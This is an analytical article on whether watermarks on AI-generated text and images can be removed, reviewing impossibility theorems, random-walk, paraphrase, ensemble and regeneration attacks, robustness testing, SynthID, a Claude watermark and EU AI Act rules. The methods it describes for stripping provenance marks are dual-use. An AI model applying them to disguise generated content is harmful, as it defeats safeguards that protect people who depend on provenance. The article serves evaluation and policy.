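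Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a request to solve a set of equations and format the solution in a prescribed way. The attacker then has no other good answer to switch to, but the provider cannot watermark the answer either, because watermarking works by choosing among good answers.

### How the walk loses the watermark

A random walk on an irreducible and aperiodic graph converges to a stationary distribution that does not depend on where the walk began. The mixing time is the number of steps it takes to get within a small distance, ε_dist, of that distribution. After that many steps, the attacker's answer is almost independent of the marked answer and so of the key. A detector with a low false positive rate seldom flags an answer that is independent of its key, so the attack usually succeeds. The provider cannot prevent this by making the detector flag more answers, because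 it would then wrongly flag more human writing.

The attacker's probability of success is at least

(1 − v/100) × (1 − ε_pos) × (1 − ε_dist) × Pr[enough changes keep the quality]

where v is the percentage of marked answers too poor for the graph conditions to cover. If the conditions cover only the better half of answers and the false positive rate is 10%, a long enough walk succeeds about 45% of the time. If they cover all but the worst 5%, the figure is about 86%. The attacker needs roughly the mixing time divided by ε_pert in proposed changes.

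The paper bounds the mixing time by a constant multiple of

1/(1 − g) × log(1/(π_min × ε_dist))

Here π_min is the smallest probability in the stationary distribution, and g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities. When g is close to 1, some effect of the starting point fades slowly. The bound is a textbook result for reversible walks. A walk produced by editing text may not be reversible, but the theorem requires only a finite mixing time.

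As a simplified example, suppose each of 200 places in a text can hold either of two equally good words, one green and one red, and the marked text has 150 green words, for a score of z = 7.07. At each step, the attacker picks a place at random and redraws its word. After t steps, a share e^(−t/200) of the places is still untouched, and the average score is 7.07 × e^(−t/200). It falls below 4 after about 114 steps and below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, after about 292. To be 99% sure of having redrawn every place, the attacker needs about 2,000 steps. The general bound is much looser, at about 28,600 steps with g = 0.995, π_min = 2⁻²⁰⁰, ε_dist = 0.01 and the constant set to 1.

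The proof has a gap where it claims that the end of the walk is independent of the key. The attacker takes the quality floor from the marked answer, which the key influenced, so the floor can depend on the key. For example, suppose a watermark's key selects one of 100 quality grades. The model writes only answers of that grade, and the detector flags every answer of that grade. Any fixed answer then has a 1% chance of being flagged. But if each grade contains 99 times as many answers as all the better grades combined, a walk that visits all permitted answers equally often will end in the original grade 99% of the time, and the detector will flag the result.

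The argument works if the attacker fixes the quality floor in advance, though the final answer may then be slightly worse than the original. Coarse grading also works, because with m possible floors the chance of a flag is at most about m times the false positive rate. With five grades and a false positive rate of 1%, that limit is about 5%. The gap matters little in practice, because the counterexample also needs a provider willing to write poor answers under most keys.

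### An equally good answer can have a different meaning

The walk preserves how well the text answers the prompt, but the text's meaning may drift. The theorem depends on the attacker being free to change the meaning. For example, if the prompt asks for a story, the provider can hide a watermark in the characters' names, and the attacker may have to change the names to remove it, unless the prompt specifies the names, in which case neither side can change them.

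One of the paper's examples is a news article about a college football player. In the watermarked version, he travelled to Indianapolis by bus from the middle of Iowa and said he was no benchwarmer. After ten accepted edits, he had driven there from Iowa City, and by the fifteenth, he said he always stands out. The watermark score fell from 7.34 to 5.35 after five edits, 4.59 after ten and 2.78 after fifteen. GPT-4 rated the altered versions as good as the original, although the quotation had changed.

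### The original test

To test the attack, the researchers used a model with 7 billion parameters to continue news articles, usually for 200 tokens, with each of three watermarks. A smaller model replaced one short passage at a time. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and a reward model, which predicts human preferences, to filter the changes. A separate judge, GPT-4, compared the attacked texts with the watermarked originals. A strong preference for the attacked text counted as +1, a strong preference for the original as −1, and anything else as 0.

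| Watermark | Mean z before | Mean z after | Mean p-value after | GPT-4's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list that changes with the context | 6.24 | 1.63 | 0.19 | −0.088 |
| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 8.21 | 1.46 | 0.21 | −0.081 |
| Keyed sampling from a secret sequence | 3.54 | 0.75 | 0.31 | −0.068 |

The quality scores look slightly better than they should, because they cover only successful attacks and ignore mild preferences. The attacker could also stop a walk as soon as z fell below 1.645, but computing z takes the key or access to the detector, which most attackers lack. This stopping rule probably explains why two of the average z values lie just below 1.645. A fully mixed walk would bring the average z to about 0 and the average p-value to about 0.5. The test therefore shows that a walk can remove a watermark well before it mixes, not that walks on real text mix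 in a practical time.

A control experiment tested whether the small model could have written the articles without the provider's text. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text to the small model's continuation in all 40 comparisons, so the attacker's model was a much weaker writer than the provider's. Detection scores rose steadily with the length of the watermarked text, as expected, but after the attack they levelled off as length increased.

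The researchers also attacked images, repainting small random squares and keeping the changes that a reward model approved. The average p-value rose from 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature and from 0.00002 to 0.21 for an older frequency-based watermark. The researchers call these results preliminary because the model that did the repainting was only a little weaker than the ones that made the images.

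The walk's advantage is that it works the same way against any watermark, as a general proof requires. They do not present it as an efficient attack. A paraphraser trained with surrogate keys can remove the watermark in a single rewrite.

### A second test with longer texts and human judges

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the theorem's assumptions separately. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote stories, essays and news articles averaging about 640 words, with three watermarks, two of which take the text's meaning into account. Seven kinds of editor then altered the texts, from one that replaced single words to one that rewrote the whole document. Each walk lasted between 100 and 1,000 steps.

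To see whether the walks removed all trace of their starting points, they took two answers to the same prompt and altered one of them. A language model was then given both originals, in both orders, and about ten versions from along the walk, and had to identify the right original for every version. The first model passed 98.8% of 4,555 tests. GPT-4o resolved all but four of the 53 failures, and a reasoning model resolved those four. In a harder set of 54 tests, with 500 sentence rewrites and very detailed prompts, the first model passed 76%, and the stronger models identified the original in all the others.

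The quality oracle was also unreliable. People compared 795 edited texts with their originals and preferred the original in 441 cases, saw no difference in 341 and preferred the edited text in 13. The best automated judge, a version of GPT-4o trained on some of these verdicts, had an F1 score of 77.4%, a measure that accounts for both wrong approvals and missed ones. About a quarter of the edits it approved had made the text worse in people's judgement. This judge was too expensive for long walks, so Harel-Canada and colleagues guided their attacks with a reward model whose F1 score was 69.8%. About a third of that model's approvals were wrong, and a walk involves hundreds of decisions.

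On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26.1% of texts. Ten volunteers then reviewed up to 20 successful attacks for each pairing of editor and watermark. Adjusting for their judgments of quality lowered the average to 10.5%.

These averages cover all 21 pairings, including editors that rarely worked. An attacker would choose a good editor, and the best one for each watermark succeeded on about 18%, 23% and 49% of texts after human review. These estimates are rough because each is based on at most 20 reviewed texts, but they are a better guide to the watermarks' robustness than the 10.5% figure.

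### Why the results differ

The original attacker could stop once the detector's score was low enough, whereas the second test's main figures were measured after a fixed number of steps. When Harel-Canada and colleagues instead used the lowest score each walk reached, average success before human review rose from 26.1% to 36.4%, so access to the detector explains part of the difference.

The amount of editing probably explains more of the gap. The original walks made up to 200 or 300 replacements in about 150 words, while the comparable walks in the second test made 250 in about 640 words, roughly a quarter as many per word. The threshold does not explain the gap, since the second test's was slightly easier to get under.

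The studies also measured quality differently. Mild preferences didn't affect GPT-4's average of about −0.08, but an attack counted as a failure if a volunteer even mildly preferred the original. The same texts could therefore do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

### What identifiable origins imply

The origin tests are strong evidence against rapid mixing, at least within the numbers of steps tried. This result was almost certain in advance for the smallest edits, because replacing 1,000 randomly chosen words in a 640-word text leaves about a fifth of the original words untouched. The test of the sentence editor is more informative. The editor made 150 rewrites, enough to reach nearly every sentence several times, but each rewrite was a paraphrase, so the order of topics and many details survived. In one essay on space exploration, a passage about a NASA programme still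 revealed the origin after 108 rewrites.

A text can lose its watermark long before it stops resembling the original. In the simplified 200-word example, the average score falls to 1.645 after 292 steps, but the text still matches the original in about 123 places. An unrelated text would match in 100, which is 3.3 standard deviations lower, so anyone holding the original could recognise the altered text. The original is a much stronger clue than the watermark because it can match in all 200 places, while the watermark adds only 50 green words to the expected 100.

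Harel-Canada and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their sentence editor removed the watermark from about 50% of texts on average before human review, even though the origin was identifiable every time. Full mixing is therefore enough to remove a watermark but isn't required.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether the graph is connected. They imagine a prompt for a story, with *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* as two good answers. Small edits leading from one to the other would pass through muddled mixtures of both, which a strict quality floor would forbid. Good answers may therefore form separate groups. Larger edits could move between groups, but they fail more often. Their judge approved 80% of single-word edits and only 36% of edits by one whole-document paraphraser. That paraphraser also took 213 seconds per step, or nearly six hours for 100 steps.

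None of these failures refutes the theorem, because it guarantees that a walk succeeds only when its conditions hold. A walk with an unreliable judge, or one that stops before mixing, does not meet them. But the failures do weaken the case that the theorem implies a practical threat. Nobody has calculated g for real text, and Harel-Canada and colleagues consider doing so infeasible, so an attacker cannot use the theorem to work out whether a given essay needs a thousand edits or a billion. Even if the walk turned out to be too slow to be practical, another attack could still succeed.

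### Whether better models will help the attacker

*Watermarks in the Sand* predicts that stronger models will favour the attacker because they can judge and edit outputs better. In a thought experiment supporting this, a prompt has N good answers, and the attacker adds a condition that about one answer in N satisfies by chance, such as a limit on the answer's hash value. A capable enough model would have to return the one answer that qualifies, leaving no freedom to embed a watermark. The models of 2023 could not follow such instructions.

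Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that checking text is easier than writing it for language models. Training teaches a model to produce plausible text, but the training data includes few drafts marked up with criticism, so the model may judge a text by its polish and miss its faults. They accept that cheap reasoning models might judge well enough to sustain the attack. Their best judge was a version of a 2024 model, so 77.4% is a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve in late 2026.

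*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that no universal quality oracle can exist for computer programs, because it would have to decide whether any given program does what its prompt specifies. That task is closely connected to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. But an attacker removing the watermark from a single program does not need an oracle that works for every program, and may be able to rely on tests or on edits that cannot change what the program does, such as renaming its variables.

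A newer impossibility argument needs neither a judge nor a walk. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (2026) considers a user who generates text by averaging the next-token probabilities of several models with independent watermarks, so that the watermarks tend to cancel out. With N models and a vocabulary of V tokens, the theorem bounds the largest remaining error in any token's probability, up to a constant, by

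√(log(V/δ)/N) + η²

where δ is the chance that the bound fails and η² limits how much the watermarks vary. For three models, a vocabulary of 100,000 and δ = 5%, the first term is about 2.2. Probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no guarantee at that size. The experiments are more persuasive. Averaging three models with about 8 billion parameters each brought z-scores of 5 to 300 below 2. This method produces new text, however, and cannot clean a text that already exists.

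### Small watermarks on images

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a separate theorem for images whose watermark is a small change to the pixels, in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*. Their attacker adds random noise to the marked image, or to a compressed representation of it, then uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean picture. The attacker needs no key, no detector access and no knowledge of the watermarking method.

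Let Δ be the greatest length of the change that the watermark makes to an image, σ the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, and L the factor by which the representation stretches or shrinks the watermark. If a detector has a false positive rate a after the attack, its miss rate is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − LΔ/σ)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

The proof uses the same overlapping clouds of noise as randomised smoothing, for the opposite purpose. Adding noise turns the marked image and its unmarked original into two clouds whose centres are at most LΔ apart. If σ is large enough, the clouds overlap so much that no test can reliably tell which one a sample came from. The reconstruction cannot restore the watermark, because it works only from the noisy sample.

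At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can find more than about 9% of attacked images when σ equals LΔ. The limit rises to 37% when σ is half of LΔ, and to 99.6% when σ is a fifth of LΔ, where the guarantee barely limits detection.

A second theorem shows that if the generative model can restore a noisy unmarked image to within a certain distance of the original with failure probability δ, it can do so from the noisy marked version with failure probability at most e^(L²Δ²/σ²) × √δ. For σ = LΔ and δ = 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 2.7%. When the restoration succeeds, the attacker gets an image close to the unmarked original, which the random walk does not guarantee.

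The difficulty is the amount of noise, because Δ is the length of the whole watermark while σ applies to every number separately. A watermark at 40 decibels on a 512 by 512 pixel colour image has a length of about 8.9 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise with σ = 8.9 would be almost nine times the full brightness range at every pixel and would hide nearly all the detail.

A compressed representation helps if it shrinks the watermark. If the watermark is only in the lowest bits of the pixel values, rounding those bits away makes L zero. Zhao and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation below 1 in their experiments, so for an image of this size the theorem would give a useful guarantee only if the representation shrank the watermark by a large factor. They also note that a designer could aim the watermark at a weak spot of the representation, which would make L larger.

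The attack works better in practice than this calculation suggests. On 500 photographs and 500 generated images, regeneration removed three of four watermarks more than 99% of the time. The theorem's bound covers even a detector with access to the original image and the exact change the watermark made, and real detectors are weaker than that. Only strong noise removed the fourth watermark, StegaStamp, and it made the pictures worse. StegaStamp distorts images to about 28.5 decibels, compared with about 40 for the others, so its changes are roughly four times as large. By the formula, removing it with the same guarantee takes about four times as much noise.

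### Watermarks that change the content

Tree-Ring and similar watermarks fall outside the theorem because they alter the starting noise, and with it the layout of the scene, rather than making a small change to an existing picture. An image made from the same prompt without the watermark might have a tree on the other side or a different sky, so the distance Δ between the two images is very large. The bound on the miss rate is then close to zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that the watermark can be removed, though removal may still be possible.

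Zhao and colleagues found that Tree-Ring resisted the regeneration attacks they tried, and they recommend research on watermarks of this kind. But Lukas and colleagues removed it with an attack they optimised using a surrogate key. The regeneration attack by Zhao and colleagues starts from a noisy version of the marked image. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* describes a later regeneration attack that starts from fresh noise, which contains no trace of the watermark.

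The random-walk theorem can apply to these watermarks because it doesn't limit how far the picture may change. If its conditions hold, the attacker can keep repainting until the layout no longer depends on the key. The result will be a different picture that suits the prompt equally well.

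## What tested robustness claims establish

The random-walk theorem shows that a long enough walk removes any watermark that meets the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't give the success rate against a particular watermark with a realistic attack budget. Researchers can narrow down that rate by running attacks and proving guarantees, but they can't determine it exactly.

### Caps, floors and the gap between them

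Fix a watermark, a false positive rate, a quality floor, an attack class and the attacker's knowledge, and let s* be the success rate of the optimal attack under those conditions. If a researcher tries one attack from the class and it succeeds on a share s of items, s* is at least s. If a certificate proves that no attack in the class can succeed on more than a share c, s* is at most c. The watermark's robustness, 1 − s*, therefore lies between a floor and a cap:

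1 − c ≤ 1 − s* ≤ 1 − s

The range of possible values for a watermark's robustness narrows when a stronger attack lowers the upper bound or a better proof raises the lower bound. An attack that fails on every item has a success rate of s = 0, so it leaves the upper bound at 1.

For the 200-token Unigram text with 150 green tokens, the certified floor on robustness meets the cap set by known attacks. The certificate guarantees detection after up to 21 edits, and an attacker who knows the green list can evade detection with 22. The gap is wide for paraphrases because, without a certificate that covers them, the floor is zero and the cap depends on the attacks tried so far. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum gave an attacker the key and detector for k-SwordStamp, and the attacker succeeded on 39.7% of texts. The best attack with the same access could succeed on anywhere from 39.7% to 100% of them.

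The 39.7% is not an upper limit for less informed attackers either. The strongest attack tested without access to the key or detector succeeded on 10.8% of texts, but a better paraphraser with no access to the key could still exceed 39.7%. Only the best possible informed attack is certain to do at least as well as every uninformed one, and its success rate is unknown.

A common testing strategy has the same problem. Gowal and colleagues defend SynthID-Image against stronger attacks than they expect in practice, because a system that withstands an attacker with full access should also withstand one without it. That follows only if the tests include the best full-access attack, which the testers may not have found.

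An attack that fails on all 200 items in a test could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

### Optimised attacks that are not optimal

A computer search for an attack can stop at a poor solution, even though researchers often call the result "optimised". The informed attack on k-SwordStamp rewrites a text one piece at a time. At each step it samples several candidates, finds those that the detector would not count as marked, and keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. It never revises an earlier choice, so a rewrite that looks best at one step can lead to a worse text overall.

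Researchers can check a search by giving it a larger budget. If the success rate keeps rising, the search had not found the best attack. They can also try it on a watermark whose optimum they can calculate. A search that needs 30 edits to remove the watermark from the Unigram text has missed a 22-edit solution, and it will probably miss good solutions on other watermarks too.

The most extreme version of an edit may not be the most damaging one. Gowal and colleagues point out that neural networks may be less robust to a small rotation than to a quarter turn. Their own "worst" setting still applies each edit at its most severe value, so the test is harsh but may miss the worst case.

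### How the choice of test changes the result

Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum scored the same attacks at two false positive rates. The table gives results, in per cent, for their own attack run without access to the key or detector. A rewrite had to keep at least 90% of the content.

| Watermark | Unaltered texts missed, 5% rate | Attack success, 5% rate | Unaltered texts missed, 1% rate | Attack success, 1% rate |
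|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMark | 13.8 | 32.6 | 54.3 | 61.3 |
| k-SemStamp | 2.9 | 33.3 | 7.1 | 48.4 |
| PMark | 2.8 | 46.1 | 4.4 | 57.8 |
| SemStamp | 6.9 | 47.9 | 15.3 | 57.7 |
| SwordStamp | 5.1 | 18.7 | 9.4 | 30.2 |
| k-SwordStamp | 3.0 | 10.8 | 6.4 | 20.6 |

Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% nearly doubled the attack's success against k-SwordStamp. It also moved SAMark from the most robust of the first four watermarks to the least robust. SAMark's detector derives part of the key from the text it is checking, so an unmarked text that stays on one topic can score very high. Keeping false positives to 1% requires raising the threshold from 7.0 to 13.5, and the detector then misses more than half of the unaltered marked texts.

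At that threshold, an attacker who left SAMark's texts unaltered would succeed on 54.3% of them, since an unaltered text keeps all its content. The best ordinary paraphraser succeeded on only 45.0%, because some of its rewrites lost too much content. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for unaltered texts.

Text length can also reverse a result, because any signal an attack leaves behind adds up over a longer text. For example, the untuned paraphrases of green-list text typically escaped detection at 500 tokens but would typically be caught at about 1,650. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum tested texts of at most 256 newly generated tokens, so their success rates may not apply to a long report.

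A test with few keys can miss the ones that resist an attack. If a fifth of all keys resist, three keys drawn at random will include none of them 51% of the time. With ten keys the chance is 11%, and with twenty it is about 1%. Testing a thousand texts under one key doesn't help, because the results are all evidence about that key.

Automated quality measures can miss damage that people notice. Gowal and colleagues showed people images with and without a watermark and asked them to look for visible flaws, collecting 10,000 ratings for each of eight watermarks. Two of the watermarks scored well on the usual software measures but poorly with people, because the software missed small but obvious flaws. Those flaws came from embedding the watermark, but an attack judged by the same software could also spoil an image without lowering its quality score.

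The last choice is whether each item gets its own best attack. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit at their most severe settings. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.72% of the edited images on average. An attacker could use whichever edit works on a given image. If the 99.72% is a plain average over the 30 edits, the miss rates add up to 8.4%, so at most 8.4% of images have an edit that works. At least 1.9% do, since that is the average miss rate for the hardest group, which combines several edits. But the attacker would have to know which edit had worked, and an offline attacker cannot check this.

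### Attack envelopes and effort curves

Researchers can reduce the influence of any single attack by reporting an envelope. For each quality floor q, the envelope is the highest success rate of any tested attack:

E(q) = max over tested attacks of Pr[evades detection and quality ≥ q]

Unlike a Pareto front of average scores, the envelope counts a text only if both happen together.

Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum calculated envelopes for six watermarks at quality floors from 65% to 95%. The attacks included sentence-by-sentence paraphrasers, a whole-text paraphraser at several settings, and their own attack with 1 to 64 candidates per step. Their new watermark, k-SwordStamp, had the lowest envelope at every floor. They also adapted their attack to each watermark's published design, which raised its success against k-SwordStamp from 8.5% to 10.8%, so testing only the generic version would have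 slightly overstated k-SwordStamp's robustness.

An envelope is still an upper bound on robustness, and adding attacks can only lower it. Envelopes for different watermarks are comparable only if researchers have tried about equally hard to break each watermark. An envelope also uses one attack setting for all texts at a given floor. If two attacks each succeed on a different 10% of texts, the envelope reflects a 10% success rate, but an attacker who could choose the right attack for each text would succeed on 20%.

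Plotting success against effort shows how much more effort a watermark requires of an attacker. With access to the key and detector, and with 4 to 64 candidates per step, the attack succeeded on 19.4% to 39.7% of k-SwordStamp texts and 52.2% to 65.5% of k-SemStamp texts. It succeeded more often with 4 candidates against k-SemStamp, the older watermark, than with 64 against k-SwordStamp. This is good evidence that k-SwordStamp makes this attack harder, but weaker evidence about other attacks. Effort is also hard to compare across attacks because it may be measured in candidates, detector queries or training time.

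These results come from English news articles that a single model wrote. Language models judged the quality, and the researchers' own attack used only one paraphraser. Code, other languages and longer texts could give different curves.

### Scoring by the weaker of removal and forgery

A watermark that resists removal can still be easy to forge, which would let someone attribute a text to a model that didn't write it. Carmona and colleagues argue that an attacker who has read a watermark's design will choose whichever attack works better against it. They therefore measure the share of forgeries that the detector accepts and the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that a removal attack erases, and score each watermark by the higher of the two.

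On a small open model, SynthID-Text scored 0.66, the higher of its results for forgery (0.06) and removal (0.66). Watermarks with a stable list survived paraphrasing, but forgers could learn them. KeyedLex, which Carmona and colleagues designed, lost about half of its signal, while the best existing alternative lost about two thirds. They conclude that every existing watermark they compared fails against either forgery or removal.

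The score is useful to anyone who must rely on both answers from a detector, such as a university that punishes students for marked essays and clears them for unmarked ones. It is less suited to other purposes. For removal alone, the second number is the relevant one, because a student who wants to hide AI use gains nothing from a watermark that is easy to forge.

The forgery and removal scores also have different scales. A forgery score of 0.66 would mean that the detector accepts two thirds of forgeries, whereas a removal score of 0.66 means that the attack eliminates two thirds of the detector's advantage over guessing. An ineffective removal attack scores 0, but at a 5% false positive rate an ineffective forgery still scores 0.05. Treating equal scores as equally bad is a judgement about harm, and Carmona and colleagues consider forgery more damaging than removal.

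### SynthID-Image

By October 2025, Google had used SynthID-Image to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they focus on making important attacks difficult and expensive. Their main goal is to prevent large-scale watermark removal by attackers who can only use the service. They consider this more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the decoder's weights.

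The training method minimises the average error over a range of ordinary edits. Full security would require minimising the error under the worst change an attacker could make to each image, a problem that Gowal and colleagues describe as largely unsolved. They looked for weaknesses with their own attacks and made sure the system withstood regeneration with weak off-the-shelf models, but they give no success rates for these tests. Their detailed results cover only 30 ordinary edits.

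The evidence for robustness to those ordinary edits is strong. With random strengths, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked images, compared with 90.62% for the best of the other methods. At the most severe settings, the figures were 99.72% and 83.37%. But these edits are not adjusted in response to the detector, so the results don't measure robustness against an attacker who searches for a weakness. The results are also for the partner version and may not carry over exactly to the one inside Google's products.

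The two versions also face different attackers. A partner who runs the encoder can compare images before and after marking, which makes attacks much easier. Google can keep such pairs private when it marks its own models' output. Gowal and colleagues add that releasing similar models might help attackers build surrogates for the internal model. If Google published the decoder, removal would become particularly easy, and preventing forgery would matter more.

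In October 2025, only Google's trusted testers could use the detector. A provider can also improve its decoder after an attack becomes known, but images already in circulation keep the mark from the old encoder. An image that escapes detection today may therefore be detected next year, while a weakness in the old mark may remain for as long as people share those images.

### Claude's text watermark

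Anthropic announced its version of SynthID-Text for future Claude models on 14 August 2026 and said that light editing would probably not remove the mark completely. The announcement gives no false positive rate, no detection rate after editing and no description of the attacker the watermark should withstand. According to the announcement, the signal is weak in short passages, in factual text and code that leave little choice of words, and in human writing that Claude has only proofread.

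Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed the watermark in early December as available on all current models and many older ones. Anthropic warns there that detection may fail if someone has heavily edited, paraphrased or translated the text, or mixed it into other writing. With some older models, the mark may be unreliable even without an attack if a developer changes certain settings. Anthropic therefore claims much less than robustness, and the academic results on SynthID-Text are consistent with its claim.

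In August, Anthropic had promised a detector for Claude's watermark but not released it, so a seller who advertised a tool for removing the watermark that month could not have shown that the tool worked. By December, Anthropic had opened a private preview of the detector to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, and to some companies that have to check their own output.

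The seller could have tested the tool on the published version of SynthID-Text, using a surrogate key. Success in that test would suggest some success on Claude's text, but Anthropic's version may use different settings and a different detection threshold. In the k-SwordStamp results, changing the threshold alone nearly doubled a success rate. The deployed watermark could be harder or easier to remove than the published one. An independent researcher in the preview could settle the question by running a stated attack on texts of several lengths and reporting how many evaded the real detector with their meaning intact.

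### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-detectable form. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as is technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article does not define an attacker or set a minimum detection rate.

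The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to help demonstrate compliance, but following it is not conclusive proof. According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations had signed by August. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July. The Commission issued its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July to define the scope of the duties.

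According to the European Commission, the duties began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while systems already on the market had until 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark content as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's code requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for most images, audio and video. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark for any text longer than 200 tokens.

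Signatories to the code must make their marking and detection robust to typical processing, such as compression, cropping, screenshots and printing. For text, typical processing includes word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation. Signatories must also assess resilience to malicious behaviour, including removal and regeneration attacks, but they decide which threats are plausible given their content and its expected use. The code does not specify whether the attacker knows the algorithm, how many queries or how much computing power they have, or what success rate would be too high.

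The required measure of resilience to malicious behaviour is also poorly suited to removal attacks. Signatories must test whether the system can verify a mark's integrity, meaning whether somebody has tampered with the mark or changed it to misrepresent the content's origin. This makes sense for forged or altered marks, but if an attack removes a watermark completely, the content looks unmarked to the detector and there is no mark to check.

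Taken literally, the requirement for text is stricter than current watermarks can meet, because it treats paraphrasing as ordinary processing. But robustness is required only as far as it is technically feasible. The code also acknowledges that text watermarks are less reliable and robust than other marks, so it lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts until better methods exist. Anthropic can therefore warn that paraphrasing may defeat its detector without necessarily breaking its commitments.

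Until recognised benchmarks emerge, signatories test their systems against internal ones. They may bring in independent experts to attack the watermark, but they don't have to. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the documentation and access to the marking and detection systems, so they could commission a stronger test than the provider ran.

The code encourages rate limits on detector access to hinder attacks, yet it requires providers to give independent researchers, journalists and several other groups free access with unlimited requests. Unlimited requests make thorough testing possible but would also help an attacker who got hold of a researcher's account, so the code calls for safeguards on expert access.

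### The value of a mark that attackers can remove

Such marks can still help detect text that nobody has attacked. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 AI-written texts and 1,000 human ones. It flags 98% of unaltered AI texts, 5% of attacked ones and 1% of human texts. If attackers have altered a tenth of the AI texts, the detector still finds 887 of the 1,000 AI texts. That would help a company keep generated text out of its training data, or a newspaper spot unaltered copies. The attackers also had to spend time or money and risk damaging their text, which is the kind of burden Gowal and colleagues aim to impose.

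The case against concerns people who treat an unmarked text as human. In the same example, about 10% of unflagged texts come from AI. If attackers alter 80% of the AI texts, the detector finds only 236, and the AI share of unflagged texts rises to about 44%, barely below the 50% share before anyone ran the detector. The detector also disproportionately misses texts that somebody meant to disguise, which are often the most harmful. The law firm Slaughter and May raises the case of a bad actor who strips the mark from a deepfake and spreads it widely, even though the provider's marking was robust.

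A positive result remains informative in both cases. Even when 80% of AI texts are attacked, about 96% of flagged texts come from AI, provided that nobody is forging the mark. But a positive result is limited evidence of authorship because, as Anthropic warns, Claude may only have translated or proofread the text.

The wording of a detector's result therefore affects how much harm its misses do. "No watermark found" is accurate, while "written by a human" would be wrong in nearly half of the unflagged cases in the second example. Gowal and colleagues describe a detector that can also return no verdict when the evidence is unclear. They recommend combining watermarks with signed metadata and with searches of stored fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of images the provider has generated. A fingerprint search can still identify an image after its watermark is gone, but false matches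 increase as the database grows.
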